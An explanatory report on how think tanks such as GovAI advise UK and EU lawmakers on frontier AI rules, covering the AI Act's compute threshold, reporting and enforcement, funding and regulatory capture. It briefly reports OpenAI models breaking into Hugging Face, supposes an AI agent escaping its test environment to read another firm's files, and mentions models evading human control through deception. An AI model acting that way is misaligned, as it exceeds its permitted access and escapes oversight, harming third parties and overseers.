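# How think tanks advise the UK and the EU on requirements for frontier AI developers

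## Frontier AI rules in the UK and the EU, and who advises on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is used mainly in UK policy and has no fixed legal definition. According to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers applied it for the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses different terms. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The UK has a respected testing institute but no law on frontier models. Think tanks help to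 work out what the EU's rules require and what any future UK rules would require.

Those who draft such rules must decide which developers to cover, what those developers must report and who tests their models. The companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, such as how much computation a training run took and what a model did in internal tests. Legislators tend to find out later. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

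Governments also have few people who could use the information. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London think tank, its director calls expertise and staffing in government bodies "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI trains such experts, so it has some interest in making this claim, but the staffing figures support it, at least in Brussels. Days before the Commission's powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The minister for AI told Parliament that the UK's institute has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

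When legislators lack technical expertise, they can write rules that developers cannot follow or regulators cannot check. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research and found several requirements that relied on tools that did not exist. The AI Act, for example, obliges developers of models with systemic risk to test them by standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. At the time, many risks had no test, and researchers disagreed about what the existing tests measured. Regulators also had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. Testing has advanced since 2024, but legislators still need someone who can tell which requirements are feasible.

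### Technical assistance

Technical assistance to a legislator means help with the definitions, numbers, procedures and draft text of rules. GovAI uses the phrase for its own work with policymakers in the UK, the EU and the US. A typical example might be a forecast of how many models a numerical threshold will cover, or a draft clause defining a serious incident.

Lobbying has a different purpose, which is to advance an interest. A developer that asks for a higher threshold so that the rule won't cover its own model is lobbying, even if its figures are good. Campaigning builds public or political pressure for a position, and it can succeed without any draft text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported, for instance, that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

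In practice, technical advice overlaps with commercial interests and political choices. A developer's engineers may know best whether a reporting deadline is workable, and their advice can be both accurate and self-serving. GovAI advises frontier developers as well as governments. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter on the details of the Act, also organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Setting a threshold is rarely a purely technical choice, since a lower one puts more companies under the law. Reuel and colleagues accept that governing AI involves value-laden decisions that better technical advice can inform but not settle.

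### Four design choices

Rules for frontier developers vary a good deal, but they all involve choices about the scope threshold, reporting duties, evaluation requirements and enforcement powers. An invented developer, Larkspur, can illustrate what each would require. The Toronto company has an annual turnover of €2 billion, has just trained a new model and plans to sell access to it in Paris and London.

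A scope threshold is the test that decides which models or companies a rule covers. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer). Larkspur has to add up the computation it used and notify the Commission if the total exceeds that figure. Although Larkspur is based in Canada, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In 2024, UK ministers instead described what they might regulate in terms of capability. Under such a rule, Larkspur would have to compare its model with its competitors' models, which is harder to do and easier to dispute but closer to what worries ministers.

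Reporting duties determine what Larkspur must tell the authorities and when. Some documents are due before release. These include a safety framework, which is the company's written policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks, and a model report, in which the company explains to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, why a particular model's risks are acceptable. Other reports are due after an event. Suppose an AI agent that runs on Larkspur's model leaves its test environment and reads files on another firm's server before an engineer stops it. Rule-makers must decide whether this is a serious incident, a near miss or not reportable, and whether Larkspur has two days or two weeks to report it.

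Another part of the rule covers evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The rule can leave these to Larkspur's own staff, require the company to bring in an external evaluator, or give a public body the right to test. It also has to set how much access testers get, because someone who can only type questions into the finished product will learn less than someone with a version whose safeguards Larkspur has switched off. Timing matters too, because a tester who receives the model three days before release has little chance to change anything.

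The Commission can enforce the AI Act if Larkspur refuses to comply or makes mistakes. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the model and require access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkspur could owe up to €60 million. For a company a tenth of its size, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. The UK government's testers can ask Larkspur for early access to its model, but Larkspur can decline.

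### How the EU makes its rules

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, amend the proposal, and both must adopt it. Their amendments can greatly change what a law covers. A legal commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts that the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not cover general-purpose models, and that legislators added them after generative AI spread. An adviser who spoke only to the Commission in 2021 would have missed the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

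The adopted regulation applies directly in every member state, but it leaves much of the detail to other texts. The Commission issues guidelines on how it interprets the law. Independent experts, with input from developers and others, drafted a code of practice that describes how companies can meet their duties. Technical standards are to come later. The Commission can also change or supplement certain details of the law, including the compute threshold, through delegated acts, which don't require a full legislative procedure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

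Harmonised European standards carry more legal weight than the code because they give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat such a company as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The 2026 regulation says codes have "limited legal effect", and for that reason legislators removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate that they comply. Advisers who want a requirement to last therefore have reason to work on the standards as well as the code.

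The AI Office applies the rules on general-purpose models across the EU. Three bodies advise it: the AI Board of member states, a Scientific Panel of independent experts, and an Advisory Forum for companies and civil society. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a non-profit, and another from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company.

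Outside experts also advise in less permanent roles. Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped draft the code as a vice-chair, and colleagues gave opinions on the Act's scope through the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, reports in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that one of its members advised the AI Office on the code and testified before the European Parliament.

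### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2026 regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed a large part of the AI Act but gave frontier developers no extra time. The delay applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers particular uses of AI such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. Standards and national authorities for these systems were not ready on time. Developers and users of these systems now have until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

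The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models in force. Article 113(b) of the AI Act applied the chapter on these models from 2 August 2025. The Omnibus replaces points (a) and (c) of that article and adds a point (d), but does not change point (b). Law firms read it the same way. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that the regulation neither suspends nor defers these duties, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems.

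If anything, supervision of frontier developers grew. The AI Office gained sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. A new paragraph also entitles the Office to adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, so the number of evaluators it can hire will depend on later budgets.

The Omnibus also shows how many versions of a text an adviser can try to influence. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. By 12 February 2026 national delegations had the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Their permanent representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, which the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) passed on to Parliament. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before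 the high-risk duties would have begun. This was very fast by EU standards, and an adviser who needed several months to produce a study would have been too late for most of the process.

### How the UK makes its rules

The UK government chose in 2023 not to propose a general AI law. In a white paper, it asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and finance, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), an overview from a privacy professionals' association, notes that the principles were not binding and that the white paper proposed no new regulator.

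This arrangement suits particular uses of AI. If a bank uses a model to assess loans, the financial regulator knows the bank and the risks. But a frontier model is used in every sector, and no sector regulator is responsible for judging whether its developer has made it safe enough. In February 2024, the UK government acknowledged this difficulty and set out a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop such models, but said it would legislate only once it was confident that this was right. A new government promised a bill that July but has not yet introduced one.

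For frontier models, the UK relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI has no legal powers and tests models by agreement with their developers. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. In the same statement, Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access to models before release. These two passages are in tension, because AISI can test the companies' models independently only if the companies consent.

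Ministers introduce most of the bills that become law in the UK, and the House of Commons and the House of Lords amend them. Individual members can bring their own bills, as Lord Holmes did with an AI regulation bill in November 2023. IAPP notes that such bills rarely pass and that members often use them to suggest policy or apply pressure. An Act can leave details to delegated rules, which ministers or regulators can update more easily than the Act itself.

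The UK has no frontier AI Act whose details need filling in, so advisers there work at an earlier stage of policymaking. They answer government consultations, and GovAI has seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They also give evidence to parliamentary committees, which cannot change the law but can question witnesses in public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, can also require written evidence and appoint specialist advisers (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

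Bills on related subjects could also cover frontier AI. In October 2026, when the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was in the House of Lords, Narayan said that ministers were considering how it might cover near misses and the risk of losing control of AI, and that they would discuss proposals with parliamentarians and technical experts. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance is leading the wider work and reports directly to the Prime Minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

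Advisers in Brussels can therefore argue about a number or a deadline in a law that already binds developers, while those in London often have to argue for having a law at all. This brings technical assistance in London closer to campaigning.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute.
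- February 2024: The UK government sets out a case for binding duties on a few developers, without a date.
- July 2024: The King's Speech promises requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the UK.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: The Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose models.
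- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, as the law firm CMS notes in its summary of the Act's phases.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- July 2026: OpenAI confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its powers of enforcement over model developers, the subject of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).
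- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- 12 October 2026: Narayan announces plans for a UK government response to serious incidents with AI agents.
- 18 November 2026: A House of Commons committee publishes the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models.
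- 7 December 2026: The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, reports Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

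## How a think tank advises governments: the Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI began in 2016 and left the University of Oxford in 2021. It became fully independent in 2024, and in April 2025 it moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about twice as many as two years earlier. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists technical assistance to UK and EU policymakers among its aims, particularly on "the design of appropriate requirements on developers of frontier AI systems". A year later GovAI added the US and broadened the aim to helping all three economies benefit from AI while limiting its risks.

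### How the advice reaches officials

Published research is the most visible channel. Some of it, such as a forecast of the number of AI models, answers questions that come up when officials draft a rule. Other work helps policymakers interpret technical results. Developers already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a minister can't judge the size of the risk from a test score alone. In 2025, GovAI researcher Luca Righetti built a simple model that converts such results into estimates of risk. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Eleven outside reviewers arrived at similar central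 estimates, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain. Officials who want to write a risk threshold into a rule need such estimates and need to know how uncertain they are.

GovAI also seconds staff, lending them to other organisations for a period. It has sent people to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, where two of them supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) describes the DSIT secondments as "implementation capacity", so these staff helped to carry out policy as well as advise on it. A secondee sees drafts and deadlines that outsiders learn about late, and the department gains a specialist it might not be able to hire. Secondments also let an organisation that wants to influence a policy see closely how officials make it.

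GovAI staff gave opinions to the EU's Joint Research Centre, but GovAI does not say which questions they answered. One question about the AI Act's scope is when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it. As a vice-chair for the Code, Anderljung went further than giving an opinion and worked on the text itself.

Much of the remaining advice is private. GovAI wrote memos for UK policymakers in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. In October 2024, while the government was preparing its promised bill, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another London think tank, held a workshop on what the bill might contain. Some of GovAI's events follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets officials speak more freely, but outsiders can't trace which argument persuaded them. Guests come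 from both government and AI companies. Speakers at GovAI's London event on 10 November 2025 included Narayan, the AI minister, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic also took part.

Training is slower but may have the widest effect. In 2025 about 18,000 people applied for GovAI's three-month fellowships, in which participants carry out a supervised research project. GovAI accepted 81 of them, although the director's introduction to the same annual report gives 74. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Recent cohorts have gone to AISI, DSIT, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI can therefore affect a rule it hasn't advised on, if a former fellow drafts it. An official and a company's policy manager who disagree over a draft may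 also both have trained at GovAI.

Very little of GovAI's advice to the UK and the EU is public. For 2023 and early 2024, GovAI lists seven items of written policy advice, six about US policy and one for a UK review of computing capacity. All five items it lists for 2024 concern US policy, even though it spent comparatively little time with US policymakers that year. This is probably because US agencies regularly ask for written comments, which advisers can then publish, while much of the advice in London and Brussels is given through memos, meetings and secondments.

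### The 2023 paper and the EU's law

GovAI and its collaborators set out the agenda behind much of this work before the AI Act was final. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to design a biological weapon or evading human control through deception.

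They argued that rules for such models have to start before release. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly during training, and safeguards on a released model can fail. Copies of a model can also spread beyond its developer's control. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. After that, a regulator who found a serious danger in LLaMA could not have recalled every copy.

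Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. One was a process in which AI researchers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives would help set safety standards. Governments could later turn the standards into legal requirements. The EU has adopted a version of this, with a code of practice now and harmonised standards to follow.

The paper also proposed registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing. Its options ranged from voluntary disclosure to compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. EU law now contains much of this too, requiring developers to notify the Commission, document risks and report serious incidents.

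The paper's remaining building block was a set of compliance mechanisms, ranging from mild to strict. Companies could certify themselves, though Anderljung and colleagues thought this would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could investigate companies, fine them and publicise their breaches. The strictest option was to require a government licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one, much as a drug needs approval before sale. The EU chose supervision, and licensing is the main part of the 2023 agenda that it left out. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could create an excessive burden.

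These similarities don't show that the paper caused the EU to act. The European Parliament had already proposed an AI Office, and the Commission had asked European standards bodies to prepare standards for the Act, as the paper's footnotes mention. Anderljung and colleagues also wrote mostly with the United States in mind. They named the US and the UK as natural leaders in this kind of regulation, but the EU legislated before either.

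### Other advisers

Several other non-profits advise on the same rules, sometimes together with GovAI. In 2024 GovAI held a roundtable with the Tony Blair Institute on the UK's role in international AI governance. Others give evidence to Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as a witness alongside techUK, which represents technology companies. The table compares six of these advisers.

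| Adviser | Main channels | Funding | What it wants from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute (London) | Research, evidence to Parliament | Mainly the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity | Legal duties and strong regulators for many kinds of harm, including those already occurring |
| Tony Blair Institute (London) | Reports, direct advice to governments | Donations, notably from Larry Ellison's foundation, and fees from governments | Narrow rules for frontier models that do not slow the adoption of AI |
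| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (London) | Policy papers, briefings, workshops | Philanthropic grants | Better preparation for extreme risks, including incident reporting |
| The Future Society (US and Brussels) | Research, input on the AI Act and the Code | Mainly philanthropic grants | Firm enforcement of the EU's rules by a well-staffed AI Office |
| SaferAI (Paris) | Ratings of developers, work on standards and the Code | Mainly philanthropic grants | Measurable risk thresholds, as in other hazardous industries |
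| ControlAI (London) | Briefings for parliamentarians, public campaigns | Donations | Binding rules on the most powerful AI and a ban on developing superintelligence |

Philanthropy pays for most of this work, but recipients such as the Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI disagree about how far a law should restrain AI development. Non-profits can still have ties to commercial interests. The Tony Blair Institute's largest donor, Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which sells computing capacity to AI developers, so readers of the institute's advice have reason to ask about his business. The Ada Lovelace Institute's main funder, by contrast, is an endowed charity with interests well beyond AI. GovAI is most similar to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and The Future Society, which also specialise in detailed policy work and rely on grants.

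### Who pays GovAI, and whom else it advises

GovAI's spending roughly tripled in two years, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 total went on staff, including fellows, and the rest on premises and running costs such as events, travel and lawyers. GovAI's listed funders for 2025 are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with many smaller donors on two giving platforms. The annual report does not list how much each one gave.

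Other documents suggest that GovAI depends heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy. In its report for 2023, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and expected a new commitment from it to cover most expenses for the next two years. Open Philanthropy announced $400,000 over two years in *GovAI General Support (November 2024)*, following an earlier grant that October. It recommended a further $2,995,207 in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, which reproduces the funder's grant descriptions. That equals about a quarter of GovAI's spending for the year, although the money may cover a longer period.

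A funder this important can shape the advice that governments receive by choosing which subjects to pay for, without asking for a particular conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a deadline in January 2026, invited projects that would help to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That covers research on how AI might assist a biological attack, but not research on how music companies should license songs for training. Fewer experts on licensing may then be available when a ministry wants advice.

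GovAI has acknowledged its reliance on a small number of donors and promised to find more, but it has been slow to do so. It planned to hire a fundraiser in 2024, and a year later planned to hire one in 2025. It also states that the recommendations in its list of policy advice are the views of individual researchers, not of the organisation. This lets researchers disagree with each other publicly, but it does not affect which projects receive money.

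The three annual reports name no AI company as a funder, though some donors in 2023 and 2024 were anonymous. But GovAI works closely with AI companies, and it helps frontier developers write their safety frameworks while also helping governments decide what those frameworks must contain. Advising developers on the frameworks was one focus of its policy work in 2025. GovAI hoped to improve this work considerably in 2026, partly to help companies comply with new laws in the EU, California and New York.

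An adviser who has seen how developers run their tests is less likely to recommend a rule that nobody can follow. GovAI's researchers also criticise the companies. In a 2025 analysis, they raised concerns about company policies that allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without them. But access to developers depends on their goodwill, and staff move between GovAI and these companies. GovAI reported that its head of partnerships and its research manager both left for Anthropic. A researcher who might apply for a job at a developer next year has a personal reason not to annoy it, and GovAI's annual reports describe no cooling-off period for such moves.

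### Regulatory capture and narrow focus

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be controlling. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called this risk "real and growing" in AI. Lobbying can cause capture, but the committee also described how it can happen without bad intentions, when officials lack technical knowledge and come to depend on a small pool of private-sector experts. It warned about groupthink for similar reasons.

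The committee was thinking mainly of companies, but the second route can also run through a charity, particularly one whose staff and alumni work with developers. Eight of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, for example, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. One of the OpenAI authors, Leung, later held the two government roles. The paper states that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. There is no sign that these authors weakened the paper, which proposed that their employers might one day need licences. But licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, and officials who relied on this group alone would have heard from few people with a reason to point this out.

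Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that rules based on private-sector expertise could favour industry, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that obtain licences. Their remedies included input from academia and civil society before any of the proposals took effect, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated.

Some critics told the House of Lords that the attention to catastrophic risk was itself a form of regulatory capture. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about AI risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Others complained that the safety debate drew attention away from copyright, bias and unreliable output. These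 critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules.

The committee partly agreed with them. It concluded that the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety and described concerns about human extinction as exaggerated. But it also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said it would be naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. GovAI's researchers wanted much the same thing. Events since then have also weakened the claim that loss of control is a distant concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's models acted outside their developer's control and broke into Hugging Face, though the harm was far below the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 1,000 deaths in the UK.

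The complaint about breadth applies only partly to GovAI. In 2025 its researchers also wrote about the labour market, legal work and the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and in November 2026 its home page featured a survey of how 185 officials use AI. But no title in its 2025 publication list mentions copyright or bias. GovAI can reasonably answer that it specialises and that the Ada Lovelace Institute and others cover such subjects, but that answer works only if ministries consult those organisations too.

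The Lords committee recommended that DSIT and regulators strengthen safeguards for internal policy work, contacts with industry and decisions to commission outside advice. Officials could measure how a proposal would affect competition, assign someone to argue against it, train more of their own staff and publish technical standards for consultation. For example, the department could ask a start-up and a consumer group to critique a think tank's memo on reporting deadlines before ministers decide.

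The government's reply disappointed the committee. When members asked Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, what the department was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies and suggested no stronger governance measures. After the formal response, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, sent the technology secretary a letter, which Wired-Gov dates to 2 May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that she criticised a lack of action to guard against regulatory capture in key public bodies.

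In the November debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell welcomed DSIT's decision to publish the conflicts of interest of senior figures. These disclosures can show that an official owns shares in an AI company, but not which think tank's memo the official read before drafting a clause, or who paid for the memo.

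In the same debate, Lord Knight said that most members leave technology regulation to "a small group of usual suspects", himself included. This is one reason Parliament will keep needing outside help. If ministers stopped using think tanks, they would have to rely more on the developers, whose financial interest is more direct. It would be better for ministers to use several advisers with different funders and to publish their advice.

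### Did the advice change any rules?

GovAI's annual reports show that it gave advice, and they name the departments, the posts and many of the events. They contain much less evidence that this advice changed any rules.

As evidence of its influence, GovAI reports that negotiators referred to its work on open models during the AI Act trilogue, the final talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It also notes that witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both chambers of the US Congress. A citation shows that someone knew of the work and found it useful to mention, but that person may already have held the same view.

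Showing that advice changed a rule requires the draft from before the advice, the advice itself and the draft that followed. Suppose a first draft gives Larkspur, the invented developer, 15 days to report an incident. A think tank recommends five days, and the second draft says five. The think tank probably caused the change if nobody else had proposed that number, but it may have had no effect if two member states and a consumer group had asked for the same thing. GovAI's annual reports do not document any case in this detail. Think tanks also have a reason to overstate their influence, because donors want results, while ministers have a reason to present borrowed ideas as their own.

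GovAI is most likely to have influenced the wording of the Code, which Anderljung helped draft as a vice-chair. But GovAI does not say which measures Anderljung proposed, or which ones other drafters would have included anyway. In the UK, GovAI staff have worked inside the department responsible for AI, but there is still no frontier AI law whose wording they could have changed.

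## Which models are covered: the EU's training-compute threshold

GovAI gives most of its advice in Brussels privately, but its researchers have published work on the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have far fewer obligations, mainly to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Developers use separate risk thresholds to decide how much risk is acceptable in a model above the compute threshold.

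### How the Act classifies a model

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold has such capabilities. According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, and training compute is one of the relevant ways to approximate them.

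Suppose that Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer, is planning a large training run. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well before a large run, the Commission asks developers, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total training compute before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The AI Office can then learn of a model months before anyone uses it. Larkspur has to give its estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, Larkspur has to keep counting its compute, because later training adds to the total.

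Developers may still disagree about when they "know" that a model will pass the threshold. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that this happens when a company commits resources to pre-training. They also asked for more clarity on how certain a developer must be.

Larkspur can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must prove that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. The Commission expects benchmark results or forecasts of them, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. Safeguards do not count towards an exemption. If Larkspur's model could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to, the Commission will treat the refusal as a way of meeting the duties. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission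 considers the arguments, and end on the day it tells Larkspur that it accepts them. Larkspur must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes as models improve. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can therefore still be well behind the leaders, and officials will consider how far above the threshold it is. This gives developers some relief as the threshold becomes outdated, but only one model at a time, and each case takes staff time.

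The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Annex XIII*, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

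A designation can start with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), part of the Commission's rules for the panel, requires a majority of members to support an alert. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate.

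Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The drafters clearly expected the Commission to use this power, since the preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says it should be adjusted over time. UK discussions of a frontier bill have favoured a similar power.

### Working out the total

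For large language models that use all of their parameters on every piece of text, developers can estimate the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

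Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The token counts are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference in compute comes from model size.

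Companies can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission uses chips that can perform 989 trillion operations a second and assumes they reach half that speed. With 10,000 such chips, Larkspur would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%.

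As a general rule, developers must count toward the threshold all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and other training after the main run. They must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only informed their engineers.

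These rules could bring the 70-billion-parameter model above the threshold. It is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP short, and generating a token with a model of that size takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. To close the gap, the developer would have to generate around 26 trillion tokens of private training data, which is more text than the model was originally trained on. That would be a lot for ordinary fine-tuning, but some developers now train models on very large numbers of the models' own attempts at mathematics and programming problems.

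### Smaller models and modified models

The Commission set a lower threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The Commission raised the number after a public consultation because the examples in its draft included small models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

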